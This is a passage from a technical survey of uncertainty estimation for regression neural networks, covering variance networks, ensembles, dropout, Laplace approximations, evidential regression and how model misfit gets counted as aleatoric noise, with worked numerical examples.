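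Stirn and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tabular datasets. Their method had the best or tied-best RMSE on all 11, beta-NLL on seven with β = 0.5 and six with β = 1, and ordinary Gaussian likelihood training on one. One of the largest differences was on a naval propulsion dataset, where the RMSE was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.0247 with their method. Cancelling the division alone gave 0.207 and stopping the gradient alone gave 0.581, so the full improvement required both changes.

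The paper's count of wins overstates the evidence on the variance. Its method had the best or tied-best log-likelihood on all 11 datasets, but the count leaves out every model whose mean was significantly less accurate than the reduced network's. On the Boston housing data, the faithful model had a log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −2.0 for ordinary training and −0.97 for a constant variance of 1. It must have predicted far too small a variance for some houses, probably because the variance output learned from residuals on targets that the mean had already fitted.

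The same guarantee means that a faithful model of this kind can never beat a model trained with the squared error, which beta-NLL sometimes did. On one dataset for predicting how effectively a given sequence guides Cas13, a protein that destroys RNA, beta-NLL with β = 0.5 had an RMSE of 0.272, against 0.279 for the faithful model. Because the faithful model drops the weighting altogether, it also loses the benefit that Nix and Weigend obtained from weighting in their third phase.

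### Warm-up and separate regularisation

A less drastic option is to use the weighting only once the mean is reasonably good. During a *warm-up*, training holds the variance constant and fits only the mean, as in Nix and Weigend's first phase. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023), Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes found that many later implementations had dropped this step. They repeated Seitzer and colleagues' sine-curve experiment with 1,000 random inputs. Fitting the mean and variance together from the start failed, even with longer training. After a warm-up, the network learned the curve but slightly overfitted the variance.

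One explanation for the failure is that training gets stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. Suppose that 100 targets come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 come from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose also that the model can fit a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The Gaussian likelihood loss then has one minimum with the mean near 2 and another with the mean near 5. The loss is lower at the second minimum by about 0.8 per target, but gradient descent that starts close to 2 will stay there. A warm-up makes a bad minimum less likely, because joint training then starts from a sensible mean.

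Sluijterman and colleagues also argue for penalising the weights of the mean and variance networks by different amounts. The regularisation a function needs depends on how smooth it is, and the mean and variance are often not equally smooth. For instance, if the noise is the same everywhere, the variance function is constant even if the mean is complicated.

In one experiment, four networks were trained without a warm-up on the function x² with heteroscedastic noise. Their mean and variance sub-networks shared no weights. The penalty on the mean was the same for all four, while the penalty on the variance decreased from one network to the next. The first network, with the strongest variance penalty, missed the changes in the noise. The second learned both the mean and the variance. The third raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there. The fourth had no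 variance penalty and failed to learn the mean, which shows that separating the sub-networks doesn't guarantee that the network learns the mean.

They then compared three training schedules on seven tabular datasets, choosing the penalties by the likelihood of held-out data. The table gives the RMSE for the three datasets with the largest differences. In each cell, the first number is for equal penalties and the second for separate ones.

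| Dataset | No warm-up | Warm-up, then joint training | Warm-up, then fixed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 8.87 / 3.31 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.12 / 0.71 |
| Energy | 2.20 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.60 |
| Concrete | 6.41 / 6.57 | 5.93 / 5.83 | 7.20 / 5.54 |

The warm-up made the larger difference on the yacht data, while separate penalties were enough without it on the energy data. Neither helped on some of the other datasets, probably because joint training already worked well there. Separate penalties were never significantly worse than equal ones. The best penalty for the variance was usually as large as the one for the mean or about ten times larger, and never smaller, so Sluijterman and colleagues suggest the factor of ten when a search would take too much computation.

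Whether to fix the mean after the warm-up is less clear. In theory, joint training should estimate the mean more precisely because it gives less weight to noisy targets. However, Sluijterman and colleagues found no consistent advantage either way. With separate penalties, fixing the mean gave a lower RMSE on the yacht and concrete data but a higher one on the energy data. Joint training clearly helped in Nix and Weigend's simulation, where the noise variance changed about fiftyfold over the inputs. The noise in ordinary tabular data may vary too little for the weighting to matter much.

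### Training residuals and fresh residuals

Even when the mean is protected, the variance estimate can be wrong, depending on which residuals the variance network learns from. This can be shown exactly for linear regression.

Suppose we fit a linear model with 20 parameters to 100 points by least squares. The model can represent the true function, and the noise is independent with variance 1. The noise in the 100 targets is a vector in a 100-dimensional space, and each orthogonal direction contributes 1 to its expected squared length. Least squares absorbs the noise in 20 of these directions into the fitted parameters and leaves the other 80 in the residuals, so the expected average squared residual on the training targets is 80/100 = 0.8.

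The absorbed noise becomes prediction error, whose squares have an expected sum of 20, or 0.2 per point. If someone measures the 100 targets again at the same inputs, the new noise is independent of that error, so the average squared residual is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

A variance network that learned perfectly from the training residuals would predict 0.8 on average, which is below the noise variance of 1. If it learned from fresh residuals, it would predict 1.2, the noise variance plus the reducible error. That is the right variance for predicting new targets but too high as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In linear regression, a statistician can recover the noise variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals, 80, by 100 − 20 instead of by 100. There is no equally simple count of how much noise a neural network has fitted. The problem also grows as the model becomes more flexible. With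 90 parameters instead of 20, the two averages would be 0.1 and 1.9.

Freezing the mean network doesn't help here if it has already memorised its training targets. Gurevich and Stuke, Detlefsen and colleagues, and Stirn and colleagues all fit the variance to residuals on the same targets used to train the mean. Sluijterman and colleagues do too, but they choose the penalties by held-out likelihood, which rules out some variances that are far too small.

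Nix and Weigend's second phase avoids this problem by fitting the variance to held-out residuals. The mean is trained on half A of the data and the variance on half B, so the targets in B affect the mean only slightly, by determining when the first phase stops. They swapped the halves because overfitting in the first phase could otherwise make the variance estimate seriously too small. Their third phase loses this protection because it trains both outputs on the same half and relies on early stopping.

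Holding out data to fit the variance leaves less data for fitting the mean. If the linear model were trained on only 50 of the 100 points, and the inputs were a random sample, its average squared residual on the other 50 would be at least 1 + 20/50 = 1.4. A variance fitted to those residuals would describe the errors of a worse model than one trained on all the data.

Cross-fitting wastes less data than a single split. Five-fold cross-fitting divides the data into five parts and trains five mean models, each on four of the parts. Each model then predicts the part it was not trained on, and a single variance network is trained on all 100 resulting residuals. In the linear example, each mean model has 80 training points, so the average squared residual is at least 1.25. This is closer to the 1.2 for a final mean model trained on all 100 points. Cross-fitting requires five extra training runs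 for the mean, which may be too much for a large network.

The same issue arises with *auxiliary uncertainty estimators*, which are networks added to a finished model to predict its errors from its inputs, outputs or internal features. The finished model doesn't change, so its predictions cannot get worse. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method of this type that works directly from the finished model's predictions, without access to its weights, and needs only a single pass through the network. This is convenient for large pretrained models. However, an auxiliary network trained on the same data as the finished model learns from residuals that are too small, so it needs examples that the finished model was not trained on.

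### Noise and error in one number

Even with fresh residuals, the variance network's output does not separate noise from error in the predicted mean. Suppose that at input P the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is correct, while at input Q there is no noise and the predicted mean is off by 1. The average squared residual is 1 at both inputs, so the best output of the variance network is also 1 at both, even though more training examples near Q could remove the error there and more near P would change almost nothing. Stirn and colleagues proved that splitting the network can stop the variance from disturbing the mean, but splitting does not provide an epistemic estimate.

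A method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty needs information that the residuals of one network don't contain. Stirn and colleagues get it from a second, cleaner set of targets. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The predicted variance was high along the edges of the digits, where compression lost detail, even though the images had no added noise. They then added noise in a rectangular patch, at an angle that depended on the digit, and trained the network again. When they subtracted the first predicted variance from the second and averaged over each digit, the patches reappeared at the correct angles.

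The subtraction works if both networks make the same errors in the mean, because these errors then cancel. For real data, Stirn and colleagues propose training one model on individual replicate measurements and another on their averages. An average of r independent measurements still has noise variance σ²/r, so the difference between the two predicted variances should be σ²(1 − 1/r), plus any difference in the squared errors of the means. With three replicates, the subtraction recovers only two thirds of the noise variance unless the user corrects for this. Stirn and colleagues applied the idea to the Cas13 data and concluded that more effective guide sequences probably also have noisier measurements. Unlike for the digits, they had no independent measurement of the noise to confirm this.

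Gurevich and Stuke train an ensemble of five pairs of networks and add the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates in the usual way. On five of the six datasets, the total uncertainty ranked the test examples better than that of an ensemble trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss. They tested only this ranking and the accuracy of the mean, so the results don't show that either estimate is correct.

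*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* presents a newer design that trains a variance network together with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. The paper assumes that mean-variance networks cannot predict epistemic uncertainty, and reports experiments that support combining the two networks. The epistemic estimate comes from the distribution over weights, so its quality depends on how well training approximates that distribution. If the Bayesian network makes a large error at some input but has low epistemic uncertainty there, a variance network that learns from the residuals would still count the error as noise.

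## Epistemic estimates from disagreement between models

The residuals of one network cannot separate noise from error in the predicted mean, but comparing several models can help. Models that fit the same data should make similar predictions where the data determine the function, but their predictions can differ where the data do not. The size of these differences serves as an epistemic estimate.

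### The law of total variance

Let θ be a model picked at random from those that remain plausible after training. Each such model gives its own mean and its own noise variance for the target at x. The law of total variance splits the overall variance of the target into two parts:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]),

where the outer average and variance run over θ. The two parts are the usual aleatoric and epistemic estimates, namely the average of the predicted noise variances and the variance of the predicted means. Gruber and colleagues use the same identity for an unrecorded input, and here the unknown model takes that input's place.

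*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) introduced this decomposition to Bayesian deep learning. In a simulation built for data selection, the epistemic estimate was high where training inputs were scarce, not where the noise was strong.

Suppose five networks predict 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9 at some input, each with a noise variance of 1.5. The average prediction is 2.0. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average, 0.02, is the epistemic estimate. Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians often do for small samples, would give 0.025. The aleatoric estimate is 1.5, so the total is 1.52 when dividing by five. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) point out in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that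 the same calculation works for any method that produces several pairs of means and variances.

Depeweg and colleagues also give a version based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is on a logarithmic scale. The epistemic part is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. This difference is the *mutual information* between the target and the model, the amount one expects to learn about the model by observing the target. If the combined prediction is roughly normal, the mutual information is about ½ log(total variance / aleatoric variance). In the example, this is ½ log(1.52/1.5), or about 0.007. If each network had predicted a noise variance of 0.01 instead, the variance of the means would still be 0.02, but the mutual information would be about 0.55. The two versions can therefore rank the same inputs differently.

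Both versions depend on how one obtains the models. Bayesian linear regression is a useful starting point because it requires no approximation.

### The exact case

The textbook chapter *Regression* assumes that y = wᵀx + ε, where the noise ε is normal with a known variance σ². The weights w have a normal prior distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S, which describes the values considered plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the training targets. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the result is

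−(1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² − ½ wᵀS⁻¹w.

Expanding the square gives three kinds of terms. Those in yᵢ² do not contain w. Those in yᵢwᵀxᵢ are linear in w. The rest are quadratic in w and combine to −½ wᵀAw, with

A = (1/σ²) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + S⁻¹.

A distribution whose log density is quadratic in this way is normal, and its covariance is the inverse of the matrix in the quadratic term. The weights therefore have covariance A⁻¹, and the prediction wᵀx at a new input has variance

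xᵀA⁻¹x.

This is the epistemic variance, and adding σ² gives the total variance. The observed targets appear only in the linear term, which moves the centre of the distribution without changing its width, so the epistemic variance depends on the training inputs, the noise level and the prior, but not on the targets.

For example, suppose the models are lines through the origin, with one weight, a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 and training inputs 1, 2 and 2. Then A = 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the epistemic variance is x²/10, which is 0.1 at x = 1 and 1.6 at x = 4. If the targets are 1, 2 and 2, the average weight is 0.9. If they are 10, −20 and 20, the average weight is 1.0. The epistemic variance at x = 1 is 0.1 for both datasets, even though the model is badly wrong for the second, where two measurements at the same input differ by 40 and the assumed noise standard deviation is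 1.

The formula assumes that the function is a straight line and that the noise level is known. It gives an epistemic variance of zero at x = 0 because every line in the model passes through the origin, whether or not the true function does.

If the noise variance σ² is unknown and estimated from the residuals, surprising targets do raise the epistemic variance, because they raise the estimate of σ². But with a very broad prior, S⁻¹ is negligible and the epistemic variance is proportional to σ² at every input. Surprising targets then scale the epistemic variance by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of inputs doesn't change.

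The formula also shows that denser sampling can compensate for noisier measurements. Each measurement contributes to A in proportion to one over its noise variance, so at the same input, 100 measurements with noise variance 1 reduce the epistemic variance as much as one measurement with noise variance 0.01.

### Ensembles

A deep network has no such formula, so practical methods build a set of plausible models in other ways. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several networks with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. When the noise is normal, the Gaussian likelihood loss is an example. One trains each network with a different random seed and applies the law of total variance to their outputs.

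If every network trains on the same examples, their disagreement reflects the initialisation and the order of the examples, but not the luck of the training sample. The variance over training runs contains both:

Var(ŷ(x)) = Var(E[ŷ(x) | D]) + E[Var(ŷ(x) | D)],

where D is the training set. The first part is the variation between datasets, after averaging over random seeds. The second is the variation between seeds on one dataset, and an ordinary ensemble estimates only this part.

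Disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset from different starting weights can miss all of the variance between datasets. In the earlier linear regression with 20 parameters and 100 points, least squares has a unique solution, so networks that reach it from different starting weights make identical predictions, even though the variance between datasets averages 0.2 at the training inputs. Bootstrapping addresses this by training each model on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. This imitates collecting a new dataset, but each model then trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples, which can make it less accurate.

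The usual epistemic estimate also fits poorly when the prediction is the ensemble's average, because it describes a typical member and averaging removes most of the seed-related error. In the five-network example, if the networks differ only by their seeds, the estimated variance is 0.025 for one network and 0.005 for the average of five.

An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five forward passes per prediction. The training runs are independent, so they can take place in parallel.

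### Dropout at prediction time

*Dropout* sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step, originally as a form of regularisation. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, one keeps dropout on after training, passes the same input through the network many times and measures how much the predictions vary. Each pass in effect uses a different set of weights, and under certain assumptions these sets approximate draws from a Bayesian distribution over weights. Kendall and Gal combined this method with a mean-variance network to estimate both kinds of uncertainty.

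The approximation can be poor, because the user sets the amount of randomness by choosing the dropout rate. Suppose the prediction is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. Dropout removes each contribution with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p to preserve the average, so a contribution c has variance c²p/(1 − p). If p = 0.25 and ten units each contribute 0.2 to a prediction of 2.0, the variance of the prediction is 0.13. If 100 units each contribute 0.02 to the same prediction, the variance is 0.013.

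The number of training examples does not appear in this calculation. Training favours low variance at the training inputs, because random variation in the prediction adds to the squared error, but unlike in Bayesian linear regression, nothing makes the remaining variance shrink in proportion to the amount of data.

Dropout needs only one training run and one set of weights, but each prediction takes many passes through the network. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used 20. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, note that these repeated passes often require too much computation to be practical.

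### Last-layer and Laplace approximations

The formula for linear regression also holds after a fixed transformation of the inputs. If φ(x) is a list of features, replacing x with φ(x) throughout gives an epistemic variance of φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x). A *last-layer* method trains a network as usual, takes the outputs of the final hidden layer as φ(x), and treats only the weights after that layer as uncertain.

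A *Laplace approximation* extends the idea to weights that affect the prediction non-linearly. It has three steps:

1. Train one network with a penalty on its weights, which corresponds to a normal prior.
2. Calculate the curvature of the total penalised loss at the trained weights, as a matrix H of second derivatives. Approximate the distribution over weights by a normal distribution centred there, with covariance H⁻¹.
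3. Find the gradient g of the prediction at x with respect to the weights. The epistemic variance is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g.

The loss has low curvature along weights that the data barely constrain, so those weights have high variance. In the example with lines through the origin, the curvature is 10 and the variance of the weight is 0.1, the inverse of the curvature, so the approximation is exact. In a deep network, the approximation covers only weights near one solution, while an ensemble can include solutions that are far apart.

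Both methods randomize the weights without retraining the network on other samples or from other starting points. The last-layer version also ignores uncertainty about the features, so if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs get the same epistemic variance. The network learned its features from the targets, so the targets can influence the estimate indirectly, unlike in true linear regression.

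Training takes no more computation than training one ordinary network. With 128 units in the final hidden layer, the extra matrix is 128 by 128, which is easy to invert. A matrix covering all the weights of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries, so the full version needs further approximations.

Approximations of this kind can distort the decomposition into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues compared several settings of one method for approximating the distribution over weights. Only one setting gave results similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower sampling method that they regard as the gold standard. The widely used variational Bayes was among the settings that did not.

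### Evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) aims to obtain both estimates from a single pass through a single network. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the unknown mean μ and noise variance σ²:

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

The prediction is γ. Meinert and colleagues give the aleatoric estimate as the average noise variance, β/(α − 1), and the epistemic estimate as the variance of μ, β/(ν(α − 1)). One can think of ν as the number of imaginary measurements behind the predicted mean. With α = 2, β = 1.5 and ν = 75, the aleatoric estimate is 1.5 and the epistemic estimate is 1.5/75 = 0.02, as in the five-network example.

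The estimate here comes from a distribution that a single network learns to output, not from variation in the training sample, the initialisation or the weights. The network learns ν from ordinary targets. Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student's t-distribution for y, and training minimises its negative log-likelihood plus a penalty λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which is meant to lower the number of imaginary measurements where errors are large.

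Meinert and colleagues show that this loss cannot determine the epistemic estimate. The t-distribution has only three parameters, while the network has four outputs, so different outputs can give the same distribution for y. For instance, α = 2, β = 0.76 and ν = 1 give the same distribution as the values above, with the same total variance of 1.52, but the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are both 0.76. The two sets of values have the same likelihood for any set of targets, so the likelihood cannot be used to choose between them.

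The penalty does not resolve the ambiguity correctly either. It is proportional to 2ν + α, which is 152 for the first set of outputs and 4 for the second, so it is smaller for the second set wherever there is any error. Moving ν closer to zero lowers the penalty further and turns the whole variance of 1.52 into epistemic uncertainty, whatever the data are.

Training normally stops long before that point, and Meinert and colleagues think this explains why the method often gives plausible results. A large residual produces a large gradient that pushes ν down, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to learn the function. In effect, the epistemic estimate depends on how quickly the prediction converged at each input. Meinert and colleagues repeated the original paper's demonstration with 1,000 points from x³ and a noise standard deviation of 3. The epistemic estimate was high outside the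 range of the training inputs, as intended, but the estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at only about 0.7. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the overall spread was about right but was wrongly divided between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

On a depth-estimation task, the evidential epistemic estimate was nearly equivalent to this overall width. Meinert and colleagues then trained an ordinary mean-variance network on the task and used its predicted standard deviation as the epistemic estimate. With longer training, this standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. The evidential method needs no more computation than an ordinary network, but on this evidence its epistemic estimate may add little to a predicted variance.

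### Can a loss function teach a network to express ignorance?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make a more general objection, which they prove for classification. A network can learn the probabilities of outcomes because the training data contain outcomes drawn with those probabilities. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need a sample of different true probabilities for the same input, but each input has only one true probability.

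Many evidential methods nevertheless average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. The consequence is easiest to derive for regression with the squared error. If the predicted distribution of μ has mean m and variance s, the average loss on a target y is

E[(y − μ)²] = (y − m)² + s.

The loss is lowest at s = 0 for any target. A network that minimises it will therefore output zero uncertainty about the mean, regardless of the number of training examples. Bengs and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any convex classification loss.

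The usual remedy subtracts λ times the entropy of the predicted distribution from the loss, which lowers the loss for wider distributions. For a normal distribution with variance s, the part of each example's loss that depends on s is then s − (λ/2) log s, which is lowest at s = λ/2. This makes the epistemic estimate positive, but it depends only on the user's choice of λ and is the same for one example as for a million. If the penalty is applied once to the whole dataset of N examples, the best s is λ/(2N). This estimate falls with N at the right rate, but Bayesian inference from N measurements at one input, with a broad prior, gives σ²/N. To match that, the user would have to set λ to twice the noise variance σ², which is unknown.

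In simulations, Bengs and colleagues estimated the probability of heads from coin tosses. Their epistemic estimate ranged from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. Without the entropy term, it was zero for every sample size from 10 to 100,000 tosses. With λ = 10, it fell over that range from 9.96 to 4.87 for a fair coin, and from 9.91 to 4.85 for a coin with a 5% chance of heads. The final values are almost equal, although the sampling variance of the observed frequency is about five times as large for the fair coin. These values are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, so the estimate falls with more data, as it should, but its level is arbitrary.

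The proof does not directly cover *Deep Evidential Regression*, which averages the predictive distributions before calculating the loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, analyse both forms of the loss and extend the criticism to regression. They confirm that many different outputs minimise the same loss in the form that averages first. They also propose comparing evidential estimates with the distribution of predictions from an ordinary network retrained on fresh samples. In a simulated classification task, they retrained a network 100 times to obtain this distribution. The evidential estimates differed from it substantially, and no value of λ that they tried removed the gap. They report that a regression simulation also agreed with the theory.

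*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about two other evidential objectives for regression. It excludes *Deep Evidential Regression* from its proof but cites the earlier analysis by Meinert and colleagues.

Defenders of evidential learning have mostly narrowed their claims. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the speed of convergence may escape the objection, because it contains information from the course of training as well as the minimum of the loss. They also argue that the exact size of the estimate matters less if a high value only means that a person makes the decision. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret evidential classifiers as a generalised form of Bayesian inference, in which the network outputs imaginary counts for each class. But they call the resulting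 uncertainty "distributional", separate from epistemic uncertainty about the weights, and accept that it need not vanish with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models clicks on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism but defends the estimate as a useful heuristic when combined with an entropy term and early stopping.

These replies support using evidential estimates to rank inputs if tests on the task at hand show that the ranking works, but they do not support treating the estimates as variances. Jürgens and colleagues likewise say the method detects unfamiliar inputs well because that task needs only a ranking.

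### Three inputs compared

In this example, a trained network receives three inputs. The first has noisy targets (variance 1), but the network has learned the function there from many nearby training examples. The second has almost no noise (variance 0.01), but no training examples nearby. The third also has a noise variance of 0.01 and has many examples nearby, but the network has smoothed away a feature of the function, so its prediction is off by 1 after every training run.

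The table compares the correct values with what each method tends to give. The split network shown learned its variance from fresh residuals.

| | Noisy, densely sampled | Clean, unsampled | Clean, misfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| True epistemic uncertainty | near 0 | large | about 1 |
| Split network's variance | about 1 | not determined by the data | about 1.01 |
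| Ensemble disagreement | near 0 | often large, but not always | near 0 |
| Dropout disagreement | often too large | unreliable | no fixed relation to the error |
| Last-layer variance | near 0 | large if the features are unfamiliar | near 0 |
| Evidential epistemic estimate | can rise with the noise | often large | can rise with the error |

A split network and an ensemble both do well at the noisy input. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate behaves like the split network's output, and the ensemble's members agree on the mean because they have enough data.

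Disagreement between models adds most at inputs where there is no training data. A split network has no residuals there, so its variance output is an extrapolation that may be too low or too high. Ensemble members also extrapolate, but they may do so in different directions, depending on how they were trained. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained several kinds of network on a noisy curve between 0 and 10 and examined their predictions between 10 and 15. With the Gaussian likelihood loss, a five-member ensemble had low epistemic uncertainty even outside the training range. With beta-NLL at β = 0.5, its epistemic uncertainty increased there. Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty inside the training range with both losses. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate stayed constant beyond 10, although the true noise kept growing. These results come from one simulated curve, but they show that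 the loss used to learn the noise can also change the epistemic estimate.

An ensemble has little advantage over a split network at the misfitted input, because its members make the same error and so their predictions agree. Last-layer variance is also low there, because many training inputs are nearby and, as in Bayesian linear regression, the formula does not include the size of the residuals.

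Evidential regression is the exception, because large residuals push ν down during training. Meinert and colleagues tested it on a function that is zero except for a pulse of height 1 and width 0.005, which their network badly underfitted. The noise variance was 0.0001 left of the pulse's centre and 0.01 right of it. They expected high epistemic uncertainty at the pulse, but the aleatoric estimate rose there too, and the epistemic estimate partly reflected the difference in noise between the two sides. Dividing each residual by the predicted width before applying the penalty made the epistemic estimate more symmetric.

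An ensemble gives almost identical estimates at the noisy and misfitted inputs, about 1 for aleatoric uncertainty and near 0 for epistemic uncertainty. This split is wrong at the misfitted input, but testing against held-out targets would not reveal the error, because the total uncertainty is about right.

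## How a model's errors come to be counted as noise

The five networks in the previous section predicted 2.0 on average, each with a noise variance of 1.5. Suppose the true mean at that input is 3.0, the true noise variance is 0.5, and further training runs would also average 2.0. The misfit is then 1.0, and the estimates compare with the true values as follows.

| | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
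| Aleatoric | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Epistemic | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The total is right, but the squared misfit of 1.0 is in the wrong row. Checking the prediction intervals against held-out targets would hardly reveal this mistake. A normal distribution with mean 2.0 and variance 1.52 has a 95% prediction interval from about −0.4 to 4.4, which contains about 98% of new targets at this input. Its 68% interval contains about 63% of them.

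The wrong split does little harm if the user only needs a range for the next target. But Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a physicist who takes noisy measurements of a process and wants to know the process itself. She needs a confidence interval for f(x), whose width depends only on the epistemic estimate. If that estimate is a variance of 0.02, her 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3, well below the true value of 3.0.

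### Why the variance output absorbs the misfit

Take one trained network with prediction f̂ at some input, and a new target y = f + ε at the same input. The residual is (f − f̂) + ε. As in the decomposition of the squared error, the cross-product averages to zero, which leaves

E[(y − f̂)²] = (f − f̂)² + σ².

A variance output that learns from fresh residuals approaches this sum. (The main text of Jiménez and colleagues has E[(y − f̂)²] where (f − f̂)² should be, which would count the noise twice. The formula in their appendix is correct.)

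The average of (f − f̂)² over training runs is the squared misfit plus the variance over runs. An ensemble's aleatoric estimate therefore tends towards the expected squared error, which already includes this variance, and adding the disagreement between members counts it a second time. In the example, this would make the total 1.54 instead of 1.52. The excess is larger where the members disagree more.

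When each input has only one target, the variance output has to pool residuals from neighbouring inputs. If the network has smoothed away an oscillation, these residuals lie on both sides of the prediction, much as noise would. For example, a network that flattens a sine wave of amplitude 1 has squared residuals that average 0.5 over each cycle, even if the targets contain no noise. Beta-NLL and a warm-up period both limit how much the loss down-weights such points, but as Jiménez and colleagues point out, any remaining misfit still counts as noise.

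### The argument that epistemic estimates are incomplete

Jiménez and colleagues build a wider argument on this result, in a position paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026. They begin with five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- *Approximation error*: even the best function that the network can represent differs from the true one.
- *Estimation bias*: finite data and regularisation pull the average prediction away from that best function.
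- *Data uncertainty*: a different training sample would have given a different prediction.
- *Procedural uncertainty*: a different random seed would have given a different prediction.
- *Distributional uncertainty*: the data in use come from a different distribution than the training data.

Approximation error and estimation bias make up the misfit, while data and procedural uncertainty make up the variance over training runs. The decomposition of the squared error assumes a single data source, so it does not include distributional uncertainty.

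Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They class all five sources as epistemic, because more data, a better model or a different learning algorithm could reduce them. Ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential regression estimate epistemic uncertainty from a distribution over predictions. None of these methods has access to the true function, so the distance from that function to the average prediction, the bias, is counted in the aleatoric estimate instead. The epistemic estimates also miss some of the variance, because each method varies only some of the things that could have turned out differently. An ordinary ensemble, for example, varies only the seed.

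Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as the spread of a distribution over models could reject the first step. They would then need another name for the misfit, which is not aleatoric because a better model could remove it.

The second step is too strong for exact Bayesian inference. Suppose the true value f comes from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone measures it once with a noise variance of 1. The Bayesian prediction is half the measurement, and the epistemic variance is 0.5. Over repeated measurements of a fixed f, the prediction has mean f/2 and variance 1/4, so the squared misfit is f²/4 and the reducible error is f²/4 + 1/4. Since f² averages 1 under the prior, the expected reducible error is 0.5, which equals the epistemic variance. The Bayesian estimate therefore does include misfit, but only on average over functions that the prior describes correctly. If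 f is 3, the reducible error is 2.5 and the estimate is still 0.5. A prior over the weights of a large network is a fairly arbitrary choice, as Jiménez and colleagues note, so in practice there is little reason to expect the estimate to account for misfit correctly.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) supports the third step. Young analyses ensembles whose members fit the training data exactly and finds that their variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial weights. Doubling this scale, a setting of the training procedure, quadruples the epistemic estimate with no change in the data.

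### Tests on simulated data and taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues tested their argument on the simulated function from the first section, which oscillates quickly with little noise below x = 0.4 and slopes gently with strong noise above it. To measure the true variance over training runs, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They then compared eight methods, including an ensemble of ten networks, on training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples.

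The ensemble missed part of the function in the oscillating region, where its aleatoric estimate was far above the true noise and its epistemic estimate was low. With more examples, the epistemic estimate fell further, although the prediction was still clearly wrong. The noise estimates in the smooth, noisy region improved.

Averaged over the test inputs, the ensemble's misfit was 0.147 with 100 examples and 0.100 with 500. The epistemic estimates are variances, so the right comparison is with the squares of these numbers, about 0.022 and 0.010. The estimates were less than half as large, at 0.007 and 0.004. Still, the misfit shrank as the dataset grew, so some of the error in separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty was temporary.

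The ensemble's disagreement also underestimated the variance alone. The true variance over training runs was 0.041 with 100 examples and 0.013 with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ensemble leaving out data uncertainty, but this can hardly be the whole explanation. In their plots, the seeds contributed more variance than the training samples at almost every input, so an ensemble that captured all the seed-related variance should have reached at least half the total.

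They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible error. That seems sensible for ensembles, but some of the Bayesian methods overestimated it. With 100 examples, the average epistemic variance was 4.2 for the Laplace approximation and 2.1 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

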